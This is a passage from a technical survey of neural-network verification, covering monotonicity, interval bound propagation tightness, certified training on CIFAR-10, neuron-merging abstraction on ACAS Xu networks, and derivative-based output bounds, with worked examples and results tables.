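| Ordinary network | 9.33 | 14.37 |
| Envelope only | 9.19 | 14.02 |
| Counterexample training and envelope | 8.92 | 11.07 |
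| Min-max network | 9.91 | 25.89 |
| Deep lattice network | 16.77 | 12.06 |

The results varied by about 3 between random splits of the data, so only the larger differences carry much weight.

### Training under general formal properties

Monotonicity compares the outputs at two inputs, as do robustness and some definitions of fairness. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, developed one training method for all such properties. Their network computes

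f(x) = g(clip(h(x); h_low(x), h_up(x))),

where h is a large network, g is linear, and h_low and h_up are small models that limit what h can pass on. To verify a property, a mixed-integer solver ignores h and lets the input of g take any value between the two limits. The cost of the proof then depends on the small models and not on the size of h.

During training, the solver looks for pairs of inputs that violate the property, and a penalty on violations grows until they disappear. A final phase adjusts g and the small models until the solver proves that no violating pair remains. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns an upper bound on the worst violation.

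Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity on nine synthetic functions of one variable, x + α sin(ωx), and obtained a proof for every one. However, the relaxation is very restrictive for monotonicity because the solver may choose the same x for both inputs and still assign them different values between the limits. A monotone model can pass only if the limits prevent h from changing the output, so that the small models alone determine it. Other properties are less affected because they tolerate some difference in output. The method enforced robustness on a convolutional network that recognises the digit zero, though with lower accuracy than a specialised method based on IBP and CROWN.

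### Measuring monotonicity in industrial networks

A failed proof does not show how much of the input space violates monotonicity. *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* (Vidot, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) uses a mixed-integer solver to compute lower and upper bounds on the volume where monotonicity fails, refining the analysis step by step. In the worked example with c = 1.5, the output falls with x1 wherever x1 > x2, which is half of the box. The method also handles discrete inputs, for which derivatives do not exist.

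They applied it to a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, where monotonicity matters for safety, and argued that the results can support certification. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) developed the certification case further in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*.

Another industrial network turned out to be far from monotone. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) examined an airborne wildfire detector made by Elbit Systems. The network compares two successive infrared images of 25 × 25 pixels, the second of which may contain a fire, and outputs a confidence score. This score should not fall if the fire becomes more intense and nothing else changes.

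Refaeli and colleagues turn this into a standard query by adding a layer in front of the network. The layer takes one number s and produces the images b + s·t, where b is a recorded background and t is a fire pattern that appears only in the second image. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks whether the score for every s between 1 and 2 is at least the score for s = 1. This is weaker than monotonicity, since the score may rise and then fall as long as it never drops below its value at s = 1.

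The verifier settled each of the 2,011 queries in under five minutes on one processor core. It proved the property for 1,134 (56%) and found a counterexample for the other 877 (44%). The speed is encouraging, but each query covers only a line segment of images for one background and one fire pattern. The counterexamples rule out using corner evaluation on this network, because even along a single line its lowest score may not occur at the lowest intensity.

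A second property was much harder to verify. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics blur it over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The property requires the detector's score to stay above the alarm threshold for every allowed position, blur width and intensity. Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the manufacturer's blur model and placed it in front of the detector, so each query had four inputs.

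| Property | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 1 | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| Blur | 4 | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

Each blur query had a graphics processor and four hours, yet 62% timed out. Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average and proofs more than two hours. (The description of the experiment mentions 1,698 blur queries, but the results add up to 2,011.)

Monotonicity could make the blur queries easier. If the score were known never to fall as intensity rises, for any position and blur width, the verifier could fix intensity at its minimum and search over the other three inputs. A designer could ensure this by making the network monotone in every pixel of the second image, if the fire only adds brightness. However, bright surroundings could then never lower the detector's score, which might raise its false-alarm rate.

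### What training on interval bounds changes

IBP training applies the usual loss function to IBP's upper bounds on each wrong class's score minus the right class's score, so the loss falls only when these bounds improve. Mao and colleagues measure the effect with tightness, the true radius of the output interval divided by the radius IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and values near 0 mean it is very loose.

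As explained earlier, two linear layers have tightness 1 on every box exactly when sign agreement holds. If no weights or products are zero, sign agreement leaves at most 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the product matrix free. This is because four paths connect any two inputs to any two outputs through a given hidden neuron. Together, these paths use each of the neuron's four relevant weights twice, so the product of the four path weights is a square and therefore positive. Under sign agreement, the four corresponding entries of the product matrix have the same signs as these paths, so any three signs determine the fourth. The signs in one row and one column therefore determine all the rest.

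Any two outputs must therefore respond to all inputs in the same direction or to all inputs in opposite directions. In an image classifier, if brightening one pixel raised the scores for both "cat" and "dog", brightening another pixel could not raise one score and lower the other. Given this restriction, it is unsurprising that very tight bounds reduce accuracy.

The IBP bounds of a randomly initialised network become looser as its width grows. The weight of an input on an output is a sum over n hidden neurons. With random signs, this sum grows like √n, while the sum of absolute values that IBP uses grows like n. Mao and colleagues derive an exact formula for the tightness of two linear layers with Gaussian weights, which is close to √(π/(2n)) for large n. This accounts for the 5.6% given earlier for n = 500. In a ReLU network, about half the neurons are inactive at any input, which raises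 tightness by a factor of about √2. Depth has a stronger effect than width, since each additional pair of linear layers multiplies the upper limit on tightness by about √(π/(2n)) again. For six linear layers of width 500, tightness is at most 0.02%.

Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) discourages paths of opposite sign that cancel. Such paths contribute nothing to the function but widen its IBP bounds, so removing them lowers the loss. Mao and colleagues prove that, for linear networks and under some conditions on the gradients, a small step that reduces the extra loss due to the box never lowers tightness.

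### Tight bounds without monotonicity

The set of active neurons in a ReLU network depends on the input, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness locally. Using the neurons active at a given input, they compare how fast the true interval and the IBP interval grow as a tiny box around that input expands. On a small MNIST network, this local measure differed from the exact tightness by at most about 0.5% for the box sizes used in training.

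High local tightness does not imply monotonicity. In the worked example, where x1 > x2, the true output radius grows at the rate |1 − c| + (1 + c), and the IBP radius grows at the rate 2(1 + c). Tightness is therefore 0.5 for c = 1, where the network is monotone, and 0.6 for c = 1.5, where it is not.

Even a network with a local tightness of 1 at almost every input can be non-monotone and have loose IBP bounds. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. Only one neuron is active at any x other than zero, so no paths conflict and local tightness is 1. But the function falls and then rises, and on [−1, 1] IBP gives [0, 2], although the true range is [0, 1].

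If training did produce full sign agreement, each score would be monotone in each pixel, but training would determine the directions. The score for "ship" might rise with the blue value of one pixel and fall with that of its neighbour. Nobody could state such a requirement in advance or use it as a specification, unlike the requirement that a loan applicant's risk should not fall as debts rise.

### Tightness and accuracy on CIFAR-10

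Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on the colour images of CIFAR-10, using the same four-layer convolutional network:

- PGD trains on the worst inputs that a gradient search can find, without computing bounds.
- COLT trains with more precise bounds than IBP's.
- IBP-R adds IBP bounds as a weak penalty.
- SABR applies IBP to a small box inside the full one, around an input found by gradient search.
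- IBP applies interval bounds to the full box.

A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a complete verifier proves robust. The accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Method | Tightness at 2/255 | Accuracy, % | Certified, % | Tightness at 8/255 | Accuracy, % | Certified, % |
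|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy even though its bounds are about 30 times too wide, while IBP training, with a tightness of 0.803, certifies 10.7 percentage points fewer images. Robustness therefore does not require high tightness, and neither does certification if a complete verifier can make up for loose bounds. At 8/255, however, the two methods with the highest tightness certify the most images.

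SABR is equivalent to IBP training when its small box fills the whole region. As Mao and colleagues shrank the box at radius 2/255, both accuracy and certified accuracy improved until tightness fell below 0.5. Tightness depended more on the size of the box propagated during training than on the radius of the robustness requirement.

Mao and colleagues also varied the depth of networks trained with IBP and found that the share of training images IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network improved certified accuracy on test images in almost every setting, though usually by less than one percentage point. These results fit their analysis, in which extra depth reduces initial tightness much more than extra width does.

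### Retuning the older methods

Each of these methods has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one configuration per method can mislead. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search of 300 trials for each method on each benchmark and kept every configuration that no other beat on both measures. They used a seven-layer network, so their figures are not directly comparable with those above. The table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10 in per cent. CROWN-IBP mixes IBP with linear relaxations, and MTL-IBP adds the IBP loss to a loss on inputs found by gradient search.

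| Method | 2/255, original | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, original | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 52.6 / 35.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 76.8 / 59.9 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 55.1 / 33.8 |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 80.0 / 64.0 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 55.3 / 34.5 |

The older methods had been poorly tuned, and part of the apparent progress since then came from comparing newer methods with their weak results. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP remain clearly better. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the best available trade-offs, and certified accuracy has hardly moved since the original IBP method.

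Even these figures are optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set. When they chose settings using held-out training images instead, test results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

Certified training does not remove the need for search. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and did not change which configurations were best. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of continually raising time limits.

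## Splitting a general network into increasing and decreasing parts

We can give any ReLU network order structure, without retraining it, by separating its positive weights from its negative ones. Each step of the calculation then either only increases or only decreases as its inputs increase. The resulting network is larger, and the bounds from this structure may be loose.

### Interval bound propagation as a monotone network

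Write each weight matrix as W = P − M, where P contains the positive entries of W, M contains the absolute values of the negative ones, and all other entries are zero. If a layer's inputs lie between the vectors l and u, its values before the ReLU lie between

l′ = Pl − Mu + b and u′ = Pu − Ml + b.

The lower bound multiplies positive weights by the lowest inputs and negative weights by the highest, and the upper bound does the reverse. These bounds equal those from interval bound propagation (IBP). For a box with centre m and radius r, IBP's lower bound is Wm − |W|r + b. If P contains the positive weights and M the absolute values of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, then W = P − M and |W| = P + M, so this bound equals P(m − r) − M(m + r) + b.

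Suppose the box shrinks, so that l rises and u falls. P and M are non-negative, so neither Pl nor −Mu can fall, and l′ cannot fall either. By the same argument, u′ cannot rise. ReLU preserves this order, so a smaller input box never gives wider IBP bounds. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) calls this ordering of pairs the southeast order and uses it to track bounds on a controlled system through time.

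Storing q = −u in place of u turns it into the ordinary componentwise order. The layer becomes

l′ = Pl + Mq + b and q′ = Ml + Pq − b,

in which every weight is non-negative. Applying ReLU to u changes q into −ReLU(−q) = min(0, q). IBP is therefore the evaluation of a monotone network at the single point (l, −u). This network is twice as wide as the original. Half its neurons use ReLU and half use min(0, x), the reflected activation from the monotone architectures described earlier. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (2021) uses a related "embedded network" to bound networks whose output solves a fixed-point equation.

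In this form, the earlier IBP calculation for the worked example with c = 1 becomes:

| Step | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, x1 + x2 + 1 | l1 + l2 + 1 = 1 | u1 + u2 + 1 = 3 |
| Second neuron, x1 − x2 | l1 − u2 = −1 | u1 − l2 = 1 |
| After ReLU | 1 and 0 | 3 and 1 |
| Output, first minus second | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

The lower bound in the last row is loose because it combines values that the two neurons reach at different inputs. Both inputs have x2 = 0, so only x1 causes a conflict.

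### Decomposition functions

A decomposition function of f is a function d(x, y) of two input vectors that never falls when x rises, never rises when y rises, and satisfies d(x, x) = f(x). A function that has one is mixed-monotone. For every x between l and u,

d(l, u) ≤ d(x, u) ≤ d(x, x) = f(x),

and in the same way f(x) ≤ d(u, l). Two evaluations at opposite corners therefore bound f on the whole box.

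The doubled network supplies such a function. Enter x as the lower bound and y as the upper bound, and let d(x, y) be the lower bound that comes out. We have just shown that it moves in the right direction with each argument. If x = y, then Px − My = Wx, so the two halves of the network agree in every layer and d(x, x) = f(x). Exchanging x and y exchanges the halves, so IBP's interval is [d(l, u), d(u, l)]. For the worked example with c = 1,

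d(x, y) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(y1 − x2).

The formula contains both x1 and y1, which is why the lower bound can use two different values for the same input.

Every ReLU network is thus mixed-monotone, but this alone does not guarantee tight bounds. Tightness depends on which of the network's many decomposition functions is used. With c = 1, the example is monotone, so d(x, y) = f(x) is also a decomposition function and gives the exact range [1, 3]. Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, obtains other mixed-monotonicity bounds from the network's derivatives, the subject of the next section.

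### The best difference of two monotone functions

If f = g − h, with g and h both monotone, then g(x) − h(y) is a decomposition function. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, show how much the choice of g and h matters. Their example is 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], whose true range is [0, 1]:

- g = x and h = 2ReLU(x − 1) give the bounds [−2, 2].
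- g = min(x, 1) and h = ReLU(x − 1) give [−1, 1].

No other pair gives a narrower interval. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width is at least the total variation of f, which is the largest sum of absolute changes in f along any increasing sequence of inputs. Between two consecutive inputs, f changes by at most the increase in g plus the increase in h, and these increases add up to at most the width over the whole sequence. Here f rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so the width is at least 2. For every f, some pair of monotone functions attains this lower bound.

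In the worked example with c = 1.5, f falls by 0.5 from (0,0) to (1,0) and then rises by 2.5 to (1,1). Its total variation along this path is 3, while the true range [0.5, 3] has width 2.5. The pair g = f + 0.5x1 and h = 0.5x1 attains the limit, with bounds of [0.5, 3.5]. IBP gives [−0.5, 3], and intersecting the two intervals gives the true range.

Fingerhut and colleagues build networks as a difference of two subnetworks with non-negative weights and add the width of the bounds to the training loss. On a test function of one variable, this reduced the width from 1.82 to 1.004 times the sampled range, with no loss of accuracy. IBP returns the same bounds, but computing them with two ordinary evaluations took about a tenth of the time. With eight layers, the bounds were also tighter than CROWN's. The tests cover only small regression problems. Because of the total-variation limit, a function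 that rises and falls many times cannot have tight bounds of this form.

### Giving every hidden neuron a direction

Splitting by sign can also make a network smaller. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) considers a network N with one output that should never exceed a threshold t. It constructs a smaller network whose output is at least N's for every allowed input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds t, neither does N's.

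The construction first makes the network larger, so that each hidden neuron affects the output in only one direction:

1. Replace each hidden neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones.
2. Work backwards from the output, which counts as increasing. Split each copy again, so that one part connects only to increasing neurons in the next layer and the other only to decreasing ones.

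A neuron is increasing if raising its value never lowers the output, and decreasing if raising it never raises the output. The direction follows from the neuron's outgoing weights and the neurons they lead to:

| Outgoing weights | Next neurons increasing | Next neurons decreasing |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | increasing | decreasing |
| Negative | decreasing | increasing |

The four classes combine positive or negative outgoing weights with an increasing or decreasing effect. Each original neuron is split into at most four copies, which all compute the same value. Each original outgoing weight belongs to exactly one copy, so the output does not change.

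After copying, all paths from a given hidden neuron to the output have the same sign. The inputs keep all their connections, so the network need not be monotone in them. Copying does not improve IBP's bounds, because every copy has the same interval as the original neuron. In the worked example, the first neuron is already increasing because its outgoing weight is positive, and the second is already decreasing because its outgoing weight is negative.

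### Merging neurons of one class

Two neurons in the same layer and class can now merge into one. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the two neurons' outgoing weights. Its bias and each of its incoming weights are the larger of the two original values if the neurons are increasing, and the smaller if they are decreasing.

Merging cannot lower the output. Suppose two increasing neurons have values v and w. Their inputs come from ReLUs and so are non-negative, which means that using the larger of the two weights on each input gives the merged neuron a value z that is at least v and at least w. Because the outgoing weights are added together, the next layer receives what it would if both original neurons had output z. Both neurons are increasing, so raising v to z and then w to z never lowers the output. For decreasing neurons, using the smaller weights makes z at most v and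 at most w, and lowering both values to z never lowers the output either. Merging also preserves the signs of the connections between classes, so we can repeat the step until each hidden layer has at most four neurons.

The proof requires non-negative incoming values, but the inputs to the first hidden layer may be negative. At x = −1, neurons with incoming weights −1 and 2 output 1 and 0, but a merged neuron with weight 2 outputs 0. If the inputs lie in a box, we can avoid this problem by subtracting the lower bound from each input and adjusting the biases to compensate.

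Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give a small example with one input x in [20, 21]:

N(x) = 3ReLU(10x) + 4ReLU(x).

Both neurons are increasing and have positive outgoing weights. Merging them gives an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 7, so the new network is 7ReLU(10x). Its output ranges over [1400, 1470], while the original's ranges over [680, 714]. The merged network is sound, but its output is far too high because the original incoming weights, 10 and 1, are so different.

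### Refinement after a false counterexample

Suppose the threshold is 800. The verifier finds that the merged network outputs 1,400 at x = 20, but the original outputs 680 there, so the counterexample is false. The remedy is to undo part of the merging and run the verifier again.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz use the false counterexample to choose which neuron to separate. For each original neuron, they multiply the change that merging made to an incoming weight by the difference between the original and merged neurons' values on the counterexample. They separate the neuron with the largest product and recalculate the weights of the group it leaves. The refined network's output lies between the outputs of the original network and the previous merged network. One refinement may not remove the counterexample, but enough refinements restore the original network, so the process must end and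 the method is complete if the underlying verifier is.

Cohen and colleagues try to avoid refinements by raising the threshold. They compute a lower bound on the merged network's output and an upper bound on the original's, and raise the threshold by the difference. In the example the difference is 1,400 − 714 = 686, so they can raise the threshold to 1,486, which the merged network never exceeds. With this step, their tool finished 2,674 queries on aircraft and digit networks, compared with 1,618 without it.

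However, raising the threshold cannot prove anything that the bounds don't already prove. The merged network's output is never below its lower bound, so it can stay within the raised threshold only if the original network's upper bound is within the old one, as 714 is below 800. The gain probably comes from computing a good upper bound on the original network. With IBP bounds, the tool finished 397 of the aircraft queries, the same number as without the step, and a tighter bounding method raised this to 851.

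### The ACAS Xu experiment

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz tested merging on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with Marabou as the underlying verifier. Copying can increase the 300 hidden neurons of each network to 1,200. They compared Marabou with and without merging, allowing 20 hours per query:

| Queries | Solved with merging | Solved without | Median time with merging | Median time without |
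|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on two safety properties | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| 900 on robustness | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved. Merging made most of these much faster to solve, but it left 88 more robustness queries unsolved. On the safety properties, the networks used to settle the queries averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals (including inputs and outputs). Merging had therefore not fully reversed the growth from copying, though the queries were still easier to solve.

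These results are now mainly of historical interest, since several current tools solve every ACAS Xu query in the verification competition.

### Two classes are enough

The soundness proof above depends on whether a neuron is increasing or decreasing, but not on the sign of its outgoing weights. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, therefore split neurons only into increasing and decreasing copies. The increasing copy keeps the neuron's positive connections to increasing neurons and its negative connections to decreasing ones, and the decreasing copy keeps the rest. This at most doubles the size of the network.

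They also remove neurons by replacing an increasing neuron with its upper bound, or a decreasing one with its lower bound, and moving this constant into the biases of the next layer. In Cohen and colleagues' example, replacing the second neuron with 21 leaves 3ReLU(10x) + 84. The output of this one-neuron network never exceeds 714, which proves the property that could not be proved using the merged network.

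Refinement needs care because merges in neighbouring layers affect each other. Suppose two increasing neurons feed two others, with weights of 1 and 0 from the first neuron and 0 and 1 from the second. Merging the later pair first gives a final connection of weight 2, but merging the earlier pair first gives weight 1. Liu, Xing and colleagues record how the merges depend on each other, and undo a merge only when no remaining merge depends on it.

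They compared their tool with the four-class tool on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, with a one-hour limit for each. At the largest radius, the new tool solved 886, compared with 327 for the better of the older tool's two settings. Its reduced networks averaged 229 hidden neurons, compared with 884 for the older tool. On a CIFAR-10 network with 600 hidden neurons, the new tool solved 34 of 48 queries, and Marabou alone solved 16. These gains are relative to Marabou and a similar verifier, Planet, so they do not establish that merging would help current tools such as α,β-CROWN.

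### Reusing work and checking proofs

The verifier normally starts from scratch after each refinement. In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) reuse cases the verifier has already ruled out. Suppose the verifier has found no counterexample in which a merged increasing neuron is active, and refinement then splits that neuron in two. At any input where both new neurons are active, the merged one was active too, and the merged network's output was at least as high. The earlier search would have found any counterexample there, so the verifier can skip the case where both new neurons are active. This is valid only if the two searches have made matching choices about the other neurons, which the tool must check.

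On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, this reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the average number of search states by 21.5%. The extra bookkeeping took nearly 10% of the running time. It also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas plain merging works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

Verifiers can contain bugs, so some produce a proof that a separate program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) extends this to reduced networks by combining a proof that the reduced network has the property with a proof that the original has it whenever the reduced one does.

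The design by Elboher, Isac and colleagues no longer uses the four classes, or any division into increasing and decreasing neurons. It takes its merging method from the verification toolbox CORA, which groups neurons with similar bounds, removes them, and adds the interval of their possible contributions to the next layer's bias. For example, neurons whose values lie in [0.09, 0.11] and that have an outgoing weight of −5 each contribute [−0.55, −0.45]. The reduced network outputs an interval that contains the original output, so the proof does not depend on whether a neuron increases or decreases that output. They expect smaller networks to give shorter proofs, but had not yet implemented or tested the method.

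## Bounds from the signs of the derivatives

A network can be monotone even though its weights have mixed signs, as in the worked example with c = 1, and its derivatives show this directly. Meyer uses the derivatives to bound the output of any feedforward network whose activation functions have bounded slopes. The method computes an interval for every derivative over the box, uses the signs of these intervals to choose two opposite corners, and evaluates the network there. If a derivative could have either sign, an error term widens the bounds.

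### An interval for every derivative

By the chain rule, a network's Jacobian is a product of its weight matrices and the slopes of its activation functions. The weights are fixed, but the slopes vary over the box, so Meyer bounds them layer by layer:

1. Compute an interval for each neuron's input from the bounds on the previous layer, as in IBP.
2. Bound the slope of the activation function on that interval. For ReLU the slope is 1 if the neuron is always active, 0 if it is always inactive, and otherwise anywhere in [0, 1].
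3. Multiply the slope intervals and weight matrices using interval arithmetic. This gives an interval [a, b] for the derivative of each output with respect to each input.

The second step also works for many smooth activation functions. Meyer assumes that the slope falls to its global minimum, rises to its global maximum, then falls again, though the first or last phase may be missing. The lowest slope on an interval is then at the global minimum if the interval contains it, and otherwise at one of the endpoints. The same holds for the highest slope and the global maximum. To add an activation function, a user supplies the function, its derivative and the locations of these two extrema. Among the activation functions Meyer found in the literature, only the binary step and the Gaussian violate the assumption, and the negated Gaussian satisfies it. SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)), satisfies it even though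 its slope ranges from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the function is not monotone.

The third step can give loose bounds because interval arithmetic treats the slopes as independent. For example, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x), so its slope is always 0 or 1. But on [−1, 1], the method computes 2·[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], because it doesn't account for both neurons switching at the same input. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) obtains tighter derivative bounds by using linear functions of the input instead of constants.

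### Two corners and an error term

Take one output f and a box from l to u, and let w_j = u_j − l_j be the width of the box in input j. Suppose the derivative with respect to input j stays in [a_j, b_j]. The midpoint of this interval decides whether to treat f as rising or falling with that input:

- If the midpoint is zero or positive, set p_j = l_j, q_j = u_j and e_j = max(0, −a_j).
- If it is negative, set p_j = u_j, q_j = l_j and e_j = max(0, b_j).

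The points p and q are opposite corners of the box, and for every x in the box

f(p) − Σ e_j w_j ≤ f(x) ≤ f(q) + Σ e_j w_j.

To prove this, let s_j be 1 for the inputs treated as rising and −1 for the others, and define g(x) = f(x) + Σ s_j e_j x_j. For a rising input, the derivative of g is at least a_j + e_j, which is never negative. For a falling input, it is at most b_j − e_j, which is never positive. So g really does rise or fall with each input as assumed, and g(p) ≤ g(x). Rearranging gives

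f(x) ≥ f(p) − Σ s_j e_j (x_j − p_j).

Each s_j (x_j − p_j) is the distance from p_j to x_j, which is at most w_j. This proves the lower bound. The upper bound follows in the same way from g(x) ≤ g(q). As in the earlier test for monotonicity, we can ignore the creases of a ReLU network.

In the worked example with c = 1.5, the first neuron is always active and the second has a slope in [0, 1]. The derivative with respect to x1 is therefore in 1 − 1.5·[0, 1] = [−0.5, 1], and the derivative with respect to x2 is in 1 + 1.5·[0, 1] = [1, 2.5]. Both midpoints are positive, so p = (0,0) and q = (1,1), where f equals 1 and 3. Only x1 has an error term, 0.5·1 = 0.5, so the bounds are [0.5, 3.5]. The best difference of monotone functions gave the same bounds. Intersecting these bounds with IBP's [−0.5, 3] again gives the true range, [0.5, 3].

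With c = 1, the derivative intervals are [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Neither contains a negative number, which proves that the network is monotone on the box. The error term is then zero, and the corner values give the exact range, [1, 3]. This check takes much less computation than the mixed-integer program of Liu and colleagues, but it can fail to recognize a monotone network, such as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x).

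The derivative method gives exact bounds on every box for the maximum of two numbers, written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) with x2 passed on unchanged, because both derivatives are in [0, 1]. Baader and colleagues proved that no relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can do this. Their theorem does not apply to the derivative method because that method evaluates the whole network at each corner.

The formula comes from control theory. Yang, Mickelin and Ozay (2018), in *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity*, used it to construct a decomposition function for any differentiable function with bounded derivatives. They point out that the formula requires bounds on the derivatives of f, which may be no easier to find than bounds on f itself. They suggest dividing the box into smaller ones, where more derivatives keep one sign.

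### Every consecutive group of layers

The formula can bound the whole network at once or one layer at a time. Bounding the whole network at once preserves the output's dependence on the original inputs, but the derivative intervals widen with every matrix multiplication. The derivative intervals are narrow when the formula is applied to one layer at a time, but this ignores the dependence between neurons that share inputs. If the activation function never decreases, each derivative in a single layer has the same sign as the corresponding weight, so the error term is zero and the formula gives the same bounds as IBP.

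The best way to divide the layers depends on the network and the box, and Meyer knows of no way to choose it in advance. The algorithm therefore applies the formula to all L(L + 1)/2 groups of consecutive layers in a network of L layers. After each layer, it intersects the bounds from all groups that end there and uses the result as the input box for later groups. The final bounds are at least as tight as those from any single division into groups. The worked example has three groups: the first layer, the second layer and both together. Intersecting the bounds from the last two gives the true range, so the algorithm finds it without a separate run of IBP.

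The number of groups grows with the square of the depth, from 28 for seven layers to 55 for ten. Every neuron in a group's last layer may also need its own pair of corners, so a group that ends in a layer of 256 neurons can require 512 evaluations.

The derivative formula's bounds cannot be looser than IBP's when the activation function never decreases, but they can be for SiLU. For a single SiLU neuron with an input in [−3, 0], the output stays in about [−0.28, 0]. IBP finds this range by checking the lowest point of the curve, while the derivative formula gives about [−0.44, 0.30].

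### Tests on handwritten digits

Meyer tested the algorithm on three ReLU networks from the 2021 verification competition. The networks classify MNIST digits and have two, four or six hidden layers of 256 neurons. For each of 250 images, every pixel could change by up to 0.03. Meyer compared the algorithm with IBP, CROWN and three tools that propagate linear functions of the inputs through the network: ReluVal, Neurify and VeriNet. The table gives the share of images on which Meyer's bounds were at least as tight as each method's, and that method's average time per image.

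| Method | 2 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | 6 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 100%, 0.012 s | 100%, 0.019 s | 100%, 0.025 s |
| ReluVal | 80%, 42 s | 74.8%, 62 s | 65.6%, 85 s |
| Neurify | 72.4%, 43 s | 72%, 62 s | 58.8%, 84 s |
| VeriNet | 70.4%, 0.012 s | 54%, 0.019 s | 15.6%, 0.026 s |
| CROWN | 70.4%, 0.78 s | 54%, 4.1 s | 15.6%, 10 s |
| Meyer's method | –, 15 s | –, 36 s | –, 69 s |

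Meyer's bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than IBP's. Meyer's method did well against CROWN on the shallowest network but did worse than CROWN as depth increased, and it took 7 to 19 times as long. VeriNet's results against Meyer's method were the same as CROWN's, but VeriNet was more than a thousand times faster than Meyer's method.

These comparisons cover bounding methods, not complete verifiers. Meyer reimplemented all the rival methods in Matlab from the original papers and left out the refinement steps that some of the tools use to decide a query. The versions are also old. CROWN dates from 2018, and its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds by gradient descent. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes α-CROWN as slower but the tightest of the incomplete verifiers.

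On a fourth digit network, which used sigmoid activations, the Matlab versions of CROWN and VeriNet failed on all 250 images. Meyer attributes this to bounds so loose that the calculation overflowed. But both tools also failed when the allowed pixel change was 1,000 times smaller, so the cause may have been numerical problems in the implementation. Meyer counts these failures as wins for the new method, so the reported 100% is weak evidence.

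### Tests on random networks

To cover more architectures and activation functions, Meyer generated two sets of networks with random weights. The 10,000 small networks had one to five layers and at most 30 neurons per hidden layer. The 1,000 large ones had five to ten layers, 500 to 1,000 inputs and 100 to 200 neurons per hidden layer. Each input could change by up to 0.1. Meyer ran the tests with ReLU, tanh, SiLU and ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and e^x − 1 for negative ones. The table gives the share of networks for which the new method produced narrower output bounds overall.

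| Comparison | ReLU | tanh | ELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, strictly tighter than IBP | 73% | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| Small, at least as tight as CROWN | 43% | 31% | 38% | – |
| Small, strictly tighter than CROWN | 12% | 10% | 17% | – |
| Large, strictly tighter than IBP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Large, at least as tight as CROWN | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Large, strictly tighter than CROWN | 0% | 2% | 100% | – |

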